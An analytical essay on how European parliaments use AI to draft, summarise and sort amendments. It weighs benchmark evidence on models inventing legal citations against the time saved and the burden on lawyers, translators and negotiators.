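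Both chambers of the French parliament also use AI to sort and classify amendments. The French government adapted a language model, LLaMandement, to summarise amendments for ministers' briefing notes. Government tools like this give parliaments another reason to use AI. If governments can summarise a thousand amendments overnight and MEPs can't, MEPs will arrive at the trilogue knowing less about their own chamber's amendments than the governments' negotiators do.

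Even Chiocchetti's stricter remarks did not rule out using AI to sort amendments. Sorting leaves every amendment as its author wrote it. Summarizing is riskier, because a minister or an MEP who reads only the summary is responding to the model's version of the text and may never learn that it omitted, say, an exception for small agencies.

### Tools that write them

The Italian Chamber of Deputies is running pilot projects with tools for drafting texts and amendments. The tools use certified data and remain under human oversight, according to Taglialatela's *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. The Senate has developed an amendment editor. A senator edits the text of a bill as she would with tracked changes in a word processor, and the software turns her changes into a formally correct amendment. It can also suggest better phrasing, but the Senate insists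 that it does not alter the content.

The Senate's editing software does write amendments, but only after the senator has decided on every change. She can therefore explain each change to her colleagues, while an MEP with forty suggestions from a chatbot may not be able to. A parliament could therefore give every member this kind of tool without much risk to the exchange that Metsola wants to protect.

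The Italian Senate reports that in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 survey, only 3% of parliaments used AI for core legislative work such as drafting bills, but 27%, including the Senate itself, planned to explore it. Bar-Siman-Tov, an Israeli law professor who edited a journal issue on the subject, stresses that the aim is to support human drafters and that replacing them would raise serious constitutional concerns.

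Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor make the boldest argument in that issue, calling AI in drafting "a constitutional imperative". They argue that constitutional principles require laws to be clear, consistent and predictable, and that human drafters often fall short because they have limited time and attention. They conclude that legislatures should use AI tools, which can reduce ambiguities, inconsistencies and redundancies, and that this will make laws more legitimate.

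The last part is the weakest. A duty to write clear laws implies a duty to use AI only if AI removes more faults than it adds and nothing else would do the job as well. The Parliament could also hire more lawyer-linguists or give them more time. Araszkiewicz and Florczak-Wątor mention generative AI but focus on using AI to find and classify legal information and to detect errors in drafts, so their argument works best for tools that check what a person has written.

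Bar-Siman-Tov adds that language models draft legislation worse than expert drafters do, "at least presently". He wrote this in November 2025, based on work with older models, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Expert drafters may also be the wrong comparison for an MEP. Without AI, an assistant with no training in legislative drafting and a deadline the same evening often writes the first version of her amendment. A model could draft better than that assistant even if it is worse than the best drafters in Brussels.

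In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier predict that AI will shift power from the executive to the legislature. American lawmakers want longer and more detailed laws, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Lawmakers lack the staff to write that detail, and lobbyists are willing to supply it. Sanders and Schneier argue that lawmakers could use AI to write it themselves and leave agencies less to decide.

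AI could likewise let MEPs write more of the detail into EU laws. The Commission often fills in that detail afterwards through delegated and implementing acts. In the March resolution, MEPs insisted that such acts stick to technical matters and that the Parliament get enough time to examine them.

But the same resolution criticises EU law as too burdensome and complex. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make laws more intricate, while Sartor and Dal Pont hope it will make them more concise. Either is possible, since AI can lengthen or shorten a text on request. MEPs have more incentive to add text than to cut it, because a member can show voters a clause she added but gets little credit for shortening someone else's. Unless the Parliament uses AI to simplify laws, easier drafting will probably make them longer.

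Some lawmakers outside the EU have already tried using AI to write laws or announced plans to do so. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written for council member Ramiro Rosário. He told his colleagues only after the vote. The text evidently met the council's needs, though a short local rule is much easier to write than an amendment to EU law.

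The United Arab Emirates announced a far bigger plan in April 2025. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, so that AI could track the effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. The government expected to make laws up to 70% faster. Even if that forecast proved right, it would not apply to the European Parliament. In the Emirates, the government writes the laws and the Federal National Council, half of whose members the rulers appoint, can only advise. An EU law takes much of its time in negotiations among MEPs and then with national governments, which a faster first draft would not shorten.

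### What parliaments report about their own tools

The best recent count of how Europe's parliaments use AI comes from COSAC (2026), the conference of parliamentary committees for EU affairs. It surveyed the national parliaments of the 27 member states and the European Parliament, with replies due by 9 February 2026, and received 36. Some parliaments with two chambers sent a joint reply. These were the most common answers:

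| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools in use (36 replies) | Bought or developed outside | 17 |
| | Developed in-house | 12 |
| Purpose (30 replies) | Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| | Research or finding information | 16 |
| | Translation | 14 |
| Benefits seen (33 replies) | Easier work processes | 25 |
| | Time saved in drafting or research | 24 |
| Main risks (33 replies) | Accuracy or reliability | 26 |
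| | Data protection, legal or ethical concerns | 22 |

The European Parliament and the Finnish parliament use both kinds of tool, so 27 of the 36 have at least one. Four more were considering one, and five had no plans. Only five named analysing legislative proposals as a purpose, although the argument for AI is strongest for checking a proposal against existing law.

The answers about whether chambers have adopted AI are fairly reliable, because an administration knows what it has bought or built. The answers about what they use it for are harder to interpret. "Drafting or summarising" was a single option, so the 18 chambers that chose it may include some that only summarise. They also include the Czech Chamber of Deputies, which had said it was still considering whether to adopt AI.

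The answers on benefits are weaker still. The Latvian parliament reported that AI had made its work more cost-efficient, although it too had yet to adopt any tools. The Danish parliament also selected cost efficiency, but commented that its tools were too new for their benefits to be known. Such answers probably reflect officials' expectations, and an administration that has just paid for a tool has a reason to expect benefits. The same bias makes the 26 replies that named accuracy as a main risk more credible, since they count against the respondents' own purchases.

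Even a careful self-report could not show whether AI saves a parliament time overall. An assistant who drafts an amendment in ten minutes instead of an hour saves her own office fifty minutes, but the parliament loses time if a translator and a lawyer then spend longer than that correcting it. COSAC asked whether chambers had seen savings, but did not ask for hours before and after, or for a comparison with similar work done without AI. The replies also describe the parliaments' own tools, so they are weak evidence about MEPs who use a chatbot on their phones.

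## Whether AI puts errors into legal texts, and who pays to find them

Chiocchetti has said that the Parliament's lawyers once spent two days disproving wrong legal advice that an MEP had received from an AI tool. According to Le Monde Informatique, the tool was ChatGPT. Neither that account nor Stanciuc's gives the legal question, the version of ChatGPT or the number of lawyers, or mentions whether the advice was used in an amendment.

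The reports of invented laws in amendments give no figures, so the number of invented citations could be five or five hundred. In July, tportal's *AI halucinacije i izmišljeni zakoni brinu Bruxelles* (2026) had "invented laws" in its headline, and in November heise online's *AI floods EU institutions with requests and hallucinations* (2026) described a flood of amendments and questions driven by chatbots.

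The closest thing to a count of such errors comes from footnotes in reports by Enisa, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers clicked on the sources and found links that did not work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes, about 5%, were wrong. Links can also break for reasons unrelated to AI, but one supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29, for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which suggests that a language model made the address up. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said a single click would have been enough to notice.

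Finding an invented law is nearly as easy, since a clerk can look up the citation in EUR-Lex, the EU's online register of its laws. Wrong legal advice takes far more work to refute. Suppose an MEP asks a chatbot about EU law and within seconds gets the answer that national agencies may already hold back their results for a year. A lawyer has to work out which act the answer might refer to, read it with all its amendments, look for court rulings on it, and then do the same for any other act that could contain such a rule.

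### What the early tests measured

In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* (2026), parliaments named accuracy more often than any other risk of AI, but this does not show how often AI makes errors. The available error rates come from tests outside the Parliament, most of which concern courts.

Two studies by researchers mostly at Stanford University have shaped the debate. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked language models about real US federal court cases, for instance who wrote the judgment or whether two cases agree. The models gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Probably nobody in Brussels uses either model today.

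The second study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), tested commercial research tools that search a legal database before they answer, a step meant to prevent hallucinations. Magesh, Dahl and colleagues found that these tools still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on fabricated references, gives the same range but describes it as the share of answers with false citations. Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that were wrong about the law and answers that cited a real source for something it does not contain. This small mistake is an example of an error that survives a citation check, because the study exists and the numbers are right.

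Tests on court cases also make AI look worse than it is at the work MEPs do. Courts have issued millions of judgments, most of which will have appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models from memory on about 24,000 items built from 1,000 US judgments, and all scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing a citation. Laws are fewer and better known. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every citation in older models' exam answers and marked 66.9% of the court precedents as false, but only 14.8% of the laws.

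The well-known scandals over invented cases in court filings are a poor guide to how many invented laws will turn up in committee, because amendments refer to regulations and directives far more often than to judgments. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that these scandals still involved prominent law firms in April 2026.

### Tests on EU law

In the most relevant test, from Luxembourg, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*) studied answers to 149 questions on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code. They tested eight systems, pairing each of four language models once with a keyword search of the legal text and once with a search by meaning. They split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the evidence supported each one.

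Between about 20% and 48% of answers about the GDPR contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system. The system that combined GPT-5 with a keyword search was among the best, at 20%. Only 1.5% of its individual claims lacked support, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and a single unsupported claim counted against the whole answer. An MEP who asks for a thorough legal justification gets more claims and so more chances of a false one.

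An unsupported claim can still be true, so the better number for an MEP is probably 10.7%, the share of that system's GDPR answers containing a claim that the evidence contradicted. The civil-law results are harder to use because the same system has either unsupported or contradicted claims in 8.3% of answers, but contradicted claims in 16.6%. The first figure can't be smaller than the second if both count the same thing.

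Das and colleagues also included questions with false premises. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. Many systems accepted the premise and described the registry as if it existed. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in its answers to 31% of the false-premise questions on the GDPR, compared with 16% of the general research questions. The sets are small (31% is eight of 26 questions), but a higher rate on false-premise questions is plausible.

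It also matters a good deal for politicians, who tend to ask leading questions. An MEP who wants a three-month deadline will probably ask a chatbot for a law she can cite rather than a neutral survey of reporting duties. Her question might be which EU law already requires agencies to publish within three months. If no such law exists, a good tool has to correct the premise.

GPT-5 was the newest model in that study and came out in August 2025, so today's best tools should do better. The GDPR has a bias in the other direction, as one of the most written-about laws in the world. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared it with Saudi Arabia's data protection law, which covers similar ground but gets far less attention. In July 2026 she asked three free models, in English and Arabic, which article of each law governs a given matter. All of them answered from memory:

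| | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Right article | 94–100% | 7–40% |
| Fabricated citation | 0–6% | 60–77% |

The results depended on which law the question concerned, and very little on the language it was asked in. Free-tier limits restricted Alrajeh to 372 of the 720 planned answers, with only 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gap between laws is far too wide for the shortfall to explain.

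A weak model probably handles a little-known EU regulation on fishing gear more like the Saudi law than the GDPR. An assistant who tries a free chatbot on the GDPR, finds it reliable and moves on to fisheries could therefore be badly misled. The chatbot's stated confidence would not alert her, because the models rated their own confidence at 0.8 or higher out of 1 for 91% of the citations they fabricated.

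Saudi Arabia sets some deadlines in implementing regulations instead of in the law itself. In one trick question, Alrajeh asked which article of the law contained such a deadline, and in six of nine answers the models wrongly attributed it to an article. The same confusion could arise with the EU's delegated and implementing acts. An MEP who believes that a deadline is in the main law may try to amend an article that does not contain it.

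### What the newest models still get wrong

*NitiBench+*, a much larger test published in November 2026, evaluated 33 models, including some that people can buy today, on 500 questions drawn from Thai court cases. To measure invented citations, researchers had the models answer from memory and checked each cited section against a collection of Thai statutes.

The best models now almost never invent laws. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The worst, the small model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53% of the sections it cited. Extra training on legal material helped only a little. A legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash invented 11.1%, compared with 14.9% for the ordinary version.

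If the Parliament's invented laws are recent, they probably come from free or outdated tools, or from a model given a garbled source, so they reveal little about what AI can do at its best. The difference in price between models is also small compared with the cost of a mistake. An answer from Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive model in the test, cost $1.74, and one from the smallest models cost about a tenth of a cent. Even at the higher price, an office could buy hundreds of answers for the cost of two days of a lawyer's time.

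*NitiBench+* also marks each answer out of ten for its verdict and legal reasoning together. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 7.78 when it could search the law, compared with 7.40 from memory alone. Giving the models the sections that the court had applied did not help much more, and the five best then scored between 7.58 and 8.04. A better search engine clearly won't fix the remaining errors. Without marks for human lawyers on the same questions, one can't tell whether a competent person would do better.

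The best commercial models also cited too many sections. They found most of the sections the court had relied on, but between 39% and 64% of the sections they cited were ones the court had not relied on. Some of these may have been relevant, but if they appeared in an amendment, somebody in the Parliament would still have to read each one.

Thai courts decide a case under the law in force at the time, which let the researchers test what happens when a model reads the wrong version. An old bankruptcy provision protected certain buyers against "the two preceding sections". A later amendment replaced those words with "Section 115", which removed the protection against Section 114. A model that read the later text for an earlier case would get the answer wrong. Across 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points on average where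 an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them where it had changed only the wording.

MEPs work with amended text all the time, because many EU laws consist mostly of changes to older laws. A chatbot trained on a directive as it stood before its last revision can mislead users by accurately quoting the outdated version.

Good prose makes such errors harder to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the Polish exam for the National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. The examiners praised the models' style and language, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, even with access to legal research. Some cited laws that do not exist, and others applied real provisions to unrelated points. The study covered older models and a single exam, but fluent writing with bad legal citations is a problem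 for a parliament, where a reader with a few minutes per amendment is likely to assume that someone competent wrote any confident legal prose.

### How often a model guesses

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, gives them general factual questions and measures how often they answer wrongly instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

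The rate varies widely among leading models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The 59% rate covers only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to those instead of declining. It doesn't mean that more than half of what the model writes is false. If, for illustration, each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, 30 remain. The model with the 59% rate gives a wrong answer to about 18 of those and declines the other 12, while the model with the 4% rate gives about one wrong answer and declines 29.

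The assistant who asked the questions still has to look up the 29 that the cautious model declined, or ask the research service. With the model that guesses, she has only 12 to look up and finishes earlier, but 18 wrong answers may go out under her MEP's name. Using the guessing model therefore shifts some of the work from the office that chose to use AI to the people who read the result.

These rates don't directly measure how often a model invents laws. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the general questions it could not answer, yet in *NitiBench+* it invented only 0.2% of the Thai sections it cited. The two figures have different denominators, since the second includes correct citations. A model that guesses wrongly about the law can also cite a real section, which *NitiBench+* does not count as invented.

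### Half an hour saved, two days lost

How many errors would it take to cancel out the time that AI saves? The Parliament has published nothing that would answer this, so the following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose AI saves an MEP's office half an hour on each amendment. Suppose also that some amendments contain a false legal claim, and that each such claim costs a lawyer 16 hours, which is Chiocchetti's two days for one person. The gain is gone when

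share of amendments with a false claim = 0.5 hours ÷ 16 hours ≈ 3%.

If AI had helped with all 370 amendments to the legal affairs committee's copyright report, the offices would have saved a total of 185 hours, but twelve false claims would have taken up 192 hours of the lawyers' time.

The result depends almost entirely on the 16-hour figure. Chiocchetti presumably picked his example because it was striking, and most errors must take less time than that. If a clerk can deal with an invented citation in 15 minutes, even one in every amendment would use up only half the time saved. If two lawyers worked on the wrong advice for two days each, the threshold falls to about 1.6%. A few plausible misreadings of real laws could therefore lose the Parliament far more time than it saved, even though it could deal with many invented laws and still save time overall.

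Even without AI, an untrained assistant will sometimes misread a directive, so this calculation should include only errors people would not have made anyway. If a good model catches more of her errors than it adds, AI saves the lawyers time as well. Testing this would require comparing the errors in a sample of amendments drafted with AI and a sample drafted without it, but MEPs do not have to disclose which amendments used it.

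The MEP's office saves half an hour however much work the errors create for others, and it doesn't compensate them. Besides the lawyers' two days, the secretariat may have to ask what a citation refers to, and translators may reproduce an invented law in 23 other languages before anyone notices the error. The other groups' negotiators may change their position because of a legal obstacle that does not exist.

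That gives the office too little reason to check. Suppose a ten-minute check of each amendment would catch some of the false claims. Checking 370 amendments would take about 62 hours, so it saves more time than it takes if it prevents at least four of the twelve 16-hour cases. An effective check would therefore save time for the Parliament as a whole, but the offices would give up a third of the time they saved to spare people they may never meet the extra work. Under Chiocchetti's coming guidelines, everyone would check AI output before it goes out. This is sensible, but an office under deadline will still be tempted to leave the checking to somebody else.

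### What a citation checker catches

Defenders of AI have a good answer to invented laws, which is that software can look up every citation before anyone reads the text. Alrajeh proposes comparing each cited article number with the official text, and argues that this would flag nearly all the fabrications she found, at negligible cost. It should work well for EU law because the software can search EUR-Lex, a central register.

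The register has to be complete, because a real law that is missing from it will look invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* checked models' citations against a collection assembled from court decisions and found that the reported hallucination rate depended on how much the collection covered. Gaps are a minor worry for EU regulations and a larger one for amendments whose justification refers to the national laws of 27 countries.

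A look-up also answers only the question of whether the cited provision exists. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) sorts legal errors by AI agents into detailed categories, several of which involve provisions that are perfectly real. The table combines some of its examples, which come from a civil code with 1,260 articles, with cases from Alrajeh and *NitiBench+*:

| Error | Example | Does a look-up catch it? |
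|---|---|---|
| Invented provision | "Article 1300" of a code with 1,260 articles | Yes |
| Real provision, wrong content | Article 1062 cited on a couple's debts, when it covers their property | No |
| Right article, wrong paragraph | A rule from paragraph 3 cited as paragraph 2 | Only if there is no paragraph 2 |
| Rule placed in the wrong act | A deadline from implementing regulations, cited as part of the main law | No |
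| Wrong version | A bankruptcy rule read without the change that narrowed it | No |

Software can also have a second language model compare each claim with the text it cites. This is easier than writing the claim, since the model has only one sentence and one article to read. It would probably catch the mix-up between debts and property. It would do less well where the dispute is over what the article means, and the second model can fail in the same way as the first. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors, warns that models sometimes distort or overgeneralise a legal document they have been given, and that even a subtle misstatement can matter in law.

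An easier safeguard would be to have the office paste the sentence it relies on next to the citation. Translators and lawyers could then compare that sentence with the amendment in a minute, and an assistant who couldn't find it would discover the problem before they did. This would leave most of the checking to the office that saved the half hour.

Neither the software nor the pasted sentence helps with a chatbot's false claim that no EU law covers a subject. An MEP who believes it may table an amendment that duplicates or contradicts an existing law, and the amendment will contain no citation to check.

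## Whether AI-written amendments crowd out debate

Checking citations does not address Metsola's main objection, because even an amendment without mistakes takes up other people's time. Her statement that drafting with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues is partly about how MEPs ought to work, but it also implies a factual claim about what happens in committee. Easier drafting might produce more amendments than members can read and negotiate. Members who did not work out their own text might also be worse at bargaining over it to reach a compromise.

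### Who pays for a cheap amendment

Much of the work an amendment requires falls on its readers. The Parliament has eight political groups, so a file can have a rapporteur and seven shadow rapporteurs. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them spends three minutes on an amendment, or 24 minutes in total, before anyone translates or discusses it. An assistant who takes an hour to write the amendment spends more time on it than all eight readers together. If a chatbot cuts her time to ten minutes, she spends less than half as much time as they do. AI saves time for the office writing an amendment but not for those reading it, unless they use AI too.

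Slow drafting also forces members to choose, because an office that can draft only twenty amendments before the deadline has to pick the twenty that matter most to it. If it can draft two hundred, it can skip that step, and negotiators have to work out which ones matter.

How much debate the extra amendments crowd out depends on what they are about. If ten amendments propose different deadlines for the same report, negotiators can settle them all in one conversation, but ten amendments to ten different articles each need their own discussion. An MEP who asks a chatbot to improve a whole proposal will get suggestions scattered across the text, which take longer to settle. The number of amendments, which officials worry about, is therefore a poor measure of the burden on a committee.

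*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an essay-writing experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, lends some support to the concern about bargaining. Its 54 participants wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question.

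The bargaining problem could be worse than the first session suggests, because defending a clause against a hostile shadow rapporteur is harder than quoting it. But MEPs usually have weeks between the deadline and the negotiations, and the later sessions suggest that people prepare when they expect questions. The members most at risk are therefore those who don't expect to be questioned.

An MEP who can't defend her amendment mostly hurts herself. The rapporteur will leave it out of the compromise, and it will probably fail if it comes to a vote. One such amendment does the committee little harm, but hundreds do a lot, because the negotiators have to discover one by one that nobody can defend them.

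Faster drafting could even lead to more conversation. When an amendment took an hour to write, tabling it was a sign that somebody cared about it a little. Once it takes a minute, tabling it is almost no evidence of that, so a rapporteur who wants to know what a group really needs has to call its shadow rapporteur and ask. That could work among eight negotiators who meet regularly, but it is less likely to work with dozens of MEPs outside the committee who have each tabled a few pages of amendments.

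### What the committee chairs noticed

The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the chairs who raised the alarm in July 2026 named three signs of AI use: a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional invented laws.

The surge in translation is the only one of these signs that concerns volume, and there is a strong alternative explanation for it. The Commission presented its proposal for the EU's 2028–2034 budget in 2025, as COSAC notes, and a large set of spending programmes came with it, including the new Erasmus+. Committees were working on these programmes in 2026. The Parliament was also two years past an election, and a new chamber has far more legislation in committee by then than in its first months. Amendments would probably have surged in 2026 even if no MEP had used AI.

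A recognisable style is better evidence that AI was involved, if the reader identifies it correctly. But it doesn't show whether the amendment's substance was generated by a chatbot or worked out by, say, a Latvian member who then used a chatbot to put it into smooth English. Metsola warned against the first use, but the second may help the member take part in the debate.

A citation to a nonexistent law is the clearest sign that an amendment was written with AI, since people rarely make up a regulation by accident. But only careless users leave this sign, so an office could table two hundred AI-written amendments without it if the citations were correct.

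Together the signs make it very likely that some MEPs' offices use AI to draft amendments. The Irish MEP Barry Andrews said that some colleagues clearly do, and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, said the institution had not been immune to "AI slop". The signs are much weaker evidence that AI has increased the total number of amendments. Neither The Next Web nor Stanciuc, who reports that officials are worried about a sharp rise, gives the number of amendments or translated pages for any year.

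The signs the chairs cited also don't show whether debate has suffered. If AI-written amendments were already crowding out debate, one would expect complaints that meetings of shadow rapporteurs had become shorter, that compromises had failed or that members could not explain their own text. The published accounts contain no such complaints. The chairs may have made them in private, but the reported evidence is about a heavier workload.

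Andrews said he fully understood why colleagues use AI, given their workload. If workload is the reason, AI-written amendments could lead to more AI use, because an office that has to deal with more of other people's amendments has less time to write its own and more reason to use a chatbot.

### Floods before chatbots

Committees and parliaments had to cope with enormous numbers of amendments long before language models could write them:

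| Year | Text | Amendments | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Reform of EU farm policy | More than 7,000 | MEPs negotiated compromises and reached a deal with governments in 2013 |
| 2013 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Nearly 4,000 | The committee postponed its vote and adopted compromises |
| 2015 | Italian constitutional reform | 82,730,460 | The Senate's president excluded nearly all of them |
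| 2022 | EU AI Act | More than 3,000 | Two committees adopted compromises in 2023 |
| 2023 | French pension reform | More than 20,000 | The National Assembly ran out of time before the article on the retirement age |

MEPs tabled their amendments to the AI Act about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The French case came ten weeks after the release, but French deputies did not need ChatGPT to table amendments in large numbers. In 2006 they tabled more than 137,000 to a single energy bill.

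Attributing a rise since 2023 to AI requires allowing for such outliers. If 99 files attract 200 amendments each and one attracts 4,000, as the GDPR did, the average is 19% higher than if all hundred had attracted 200. Comparing medians would avoid this problem, but the texts compared would still have to be of the same kind. The 370 amendments to the copyright report in 2025 were changes to a non-binding text, so comparing them with the GDPR's thousands can't show a fall.

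The outcomes in the table depended more on time limits than on the number of amendments. In the clearest example of amendments crowding out debate, the French government had chosen a procedure with a fixed deadline, so time spent on minor amendments left less for the retirement age. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee also had more amendments to the GDPR than its timetable allowed for, but it was able to postpone its vote from spring 2013 to October. Its rapporteur, Jan Philipp Albrecht, used the extra time to negotiate compromises with the other groups, and the committee adopted the result by a very large majority.

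On most EU laws, then, large numbers of amendments are more likely to delay debate than to prevent it. Delay also does harm, because it keeps useful laws from taking effect and ties up negotiators who are needed for other laws. Debate is more at risk when the Parliament can't wait, as with the spending programmes that must be ready when the new EU budget starts in 2028.

### Amendments copied from lobbyists

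Many of the amendments to the GDPR were also not the MEPs' own work. In February 2013 the German journalist Richard Gutjahr and the data agency OpenDataCity launched LobbyPlag, a website that showed amendments beside papers that lobbyists had sent to MEPs, with the matching words highlighted. It built on comparisons by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The site revealed that MEPs had copied passages word for word from companies and trade associations, including Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce.

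Lobbyists had therefore already made drafting almost effortless for MEPs, at least on laws that threatened somebody's profits. AI does the same for laws that no lobbyist cares about. If AI is behind the recent rise in amendments, the rise should be steepest on obscure laws, where MEPs used to have to write their own amendments or do without. A rise mainly on heavily lobbied laws would suggest that lobbying is still the cause.

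LobbyPlag's method would not work on chatbot text, because a chatbot usually doesn't copy from a single document that someone could find. AI also makes it harder to expose amendments written by lobbyists. A trade association that sends the same wording to twelve offices leaves twelve matching amendments, but if it has a model rephrase the wording for each office, twelve members seem to have reached the same view independently. Negotiators then overestimate support for the idea and have more text to read.

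### Amendments as obstruction

Members sometimes table amendments only to stop a vote. This works because a chamber has to deal with amendments in a set order. Bar-Siman-Tov explains that Federico Bonomi, Nicola Lupo and Giovanni Piccirilli compare the procedure to an algorithm, a fixed sequence of steps that each require a yes-or-no decision. Anyone who can add steps faster than the chamber can complete them can delay the vote indefinitely.

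In an extreme case, Roberto Calderoli used software to generate 82,730,460 amendments in September 2015 by changing words and punctuation. The Italian Senate voted on 713,263 amendments between May 2001 and June 2025, according to its own figures, so Calderoli tabled about 116 times that number in one day. Voting on his amendments at one minute each would have taken 157 years without a break.

The obstruction failed within a week, when the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, excluded nearly all of the amendments on 29 September. The Senate approved the reform two weeks later. The sorting software had put the amendments in order by then, but the vote could go ahead only because of Grasso's ruling, since the Senate could not have voted on 82 million amendments even after they were sorted.

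Grasso could make that ruling because nobody believed that a senator had 82 million separate ideas. A language model makes it possible to produce a smaller, more convincing flood of amendments. If fifty members each tabled a hundred different amendments, all sensibly worded and justified, a president who rejected them would be silencing fifty members based only on a suspicion that the amendments weren't genuine.

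Large numbers of AI-written amendments would also be harder to sort. Similis, the Senate's tool for grouping amendments, works very well on short amendments that share many words, but less well on wordy texts or texts with a varied vocabulary, both of which a chatbot can produce on request. The Senate has therefore worked with Roma Tre University to test another method, CLAMSE, which uses a language model to compare meanings.

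The Senate now lists "algorithmic obstruction" among the possible abuses of generative AI, and it told COSAC in 2026 that AI could be misused for procedural obstruction. Gangi Chiodo (2026), in *The hand on the pen*, counts deliberate flooding among the constitutional risks of AI in the amendment phase. Both are warnings about what could happen, and the Senate's only example, Calderoli's, involved no language model.

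Filing large numbers of amendments to obstruct a law is less promising in the European Parliament. Each compromise disposes of the individual amendments on its point, so a majority that has agreed on its compromises can get through thousands of amendments quickly. Ordinary members who submit too many chatbot suggestions are probably a bigger problem in Brussels than members trying to obstruct, because they want their amendments to pass and their colleagues owe those amendments a reading.

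### Whether AI can win back the time

Supporters reply that AI can also deal with the large number of amendments. Discussing the Italian case, Bar-Siman-Tov says that language models could massively increase the amount of legislative text and could also help parliaments process it. Bonomi, Lupo and Piccirilli (2025), in *Logical and procedural rules for parliamentary amendments*, add that parliaments have kept refining how they handle amendments and respond to filibusters. On this view, a large number of amendments is a reason to improve the procedure and the tools.

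There is a good case for using software to group amendments. Among 370 amendments there are 68,265 possible pairs, and among 740 there are 273,430, so doubling the amendments roughly quadruples the comparisons a clerk might have to make. Amendments to different articles seldom need comparing, so the real numbers are lower, but they still grow faster than the number of amendments. Software can make the comparisons in seconds. The Senate introduced its grouping tool partly to handle peaks caused by filibusters, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union.

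Summaries save more reading but can leave out what members need to debate. The Senato della Repubblica's paper includes a sample of automatic summaries of amendments to an Italian bill on AI. Three of these amendments would insert the same words about fundamental rights. The summaries of two mention that they also delete a guarantee of oversight of AI's economic and social risks, but the summary of the third mentions only the insertion. The printed text of the third amendment lacks the words that mark where the deletion ends, which may explain the omission. Still, a senator who read only the summaries would have concluded that one of her three colleagues wanted to keep the guarantee.

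The Senate is testing AI on amendments so full of cross-references that hardly anyone can understand them, but it warns that checking an AI explanation may take as much work as writing one. Its information dates from June 2025, and newer models should make fewer mistakes. Even so, AI summaries save little time for anyone who still has to check each one against the amendment.

Human checking can also become a formality. Senate staff sometimes have only a few hours, often in the evening or at night, to put thousands of amendments in order. Gangi Chiodo draws on research into automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and concludes that nominal human oversight is necessary but not sufficient. A clerk who approves a machine's order at two in the morning may not notice that the software put a real alternative among the duplicates.

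Even with a perfect tool, members could spend the hours they save either talking to each other, as supporters hope, or writing more amendments. The office that tables an amendment gains if it passes but does only a small part of the work of reading it, so making amendments faster to read may simply lead offices to table more of them.

### Limits on numbers

A cap on amendments would work whether a chatbot, a lobbyist or a member's assistant wrote them, so nobody would have to detect AI. The Parliament already limits each member to 20 written questions to the Commission and other institutions in any three-month period.

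Amendments are harder to ration fairly. The GDPR's nearly 4,000 amendments come to fewer than six for each of today's 720 MEPs, so even a strict cap of ten each would allow that many. The cap would mainly restrict shadow rapporteurs, who table many amendments because they act for their whole group, and who also negotiate the compromises. Members could also get around the cap by packing several changes into one amendment or asking colleagues to sign the extra ones.

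A quota for each political group would avoid some of this. Each group would have to choose which amendments to submit, and its members would have to argue their case to each other before the deadline. That would restore the choice that slow drafting required and create some of the exchange that Metsola wants. But members who disagree with their own group would find it harder to be heard, and the Parliament would need a separate arrangement for those who belong to no group.

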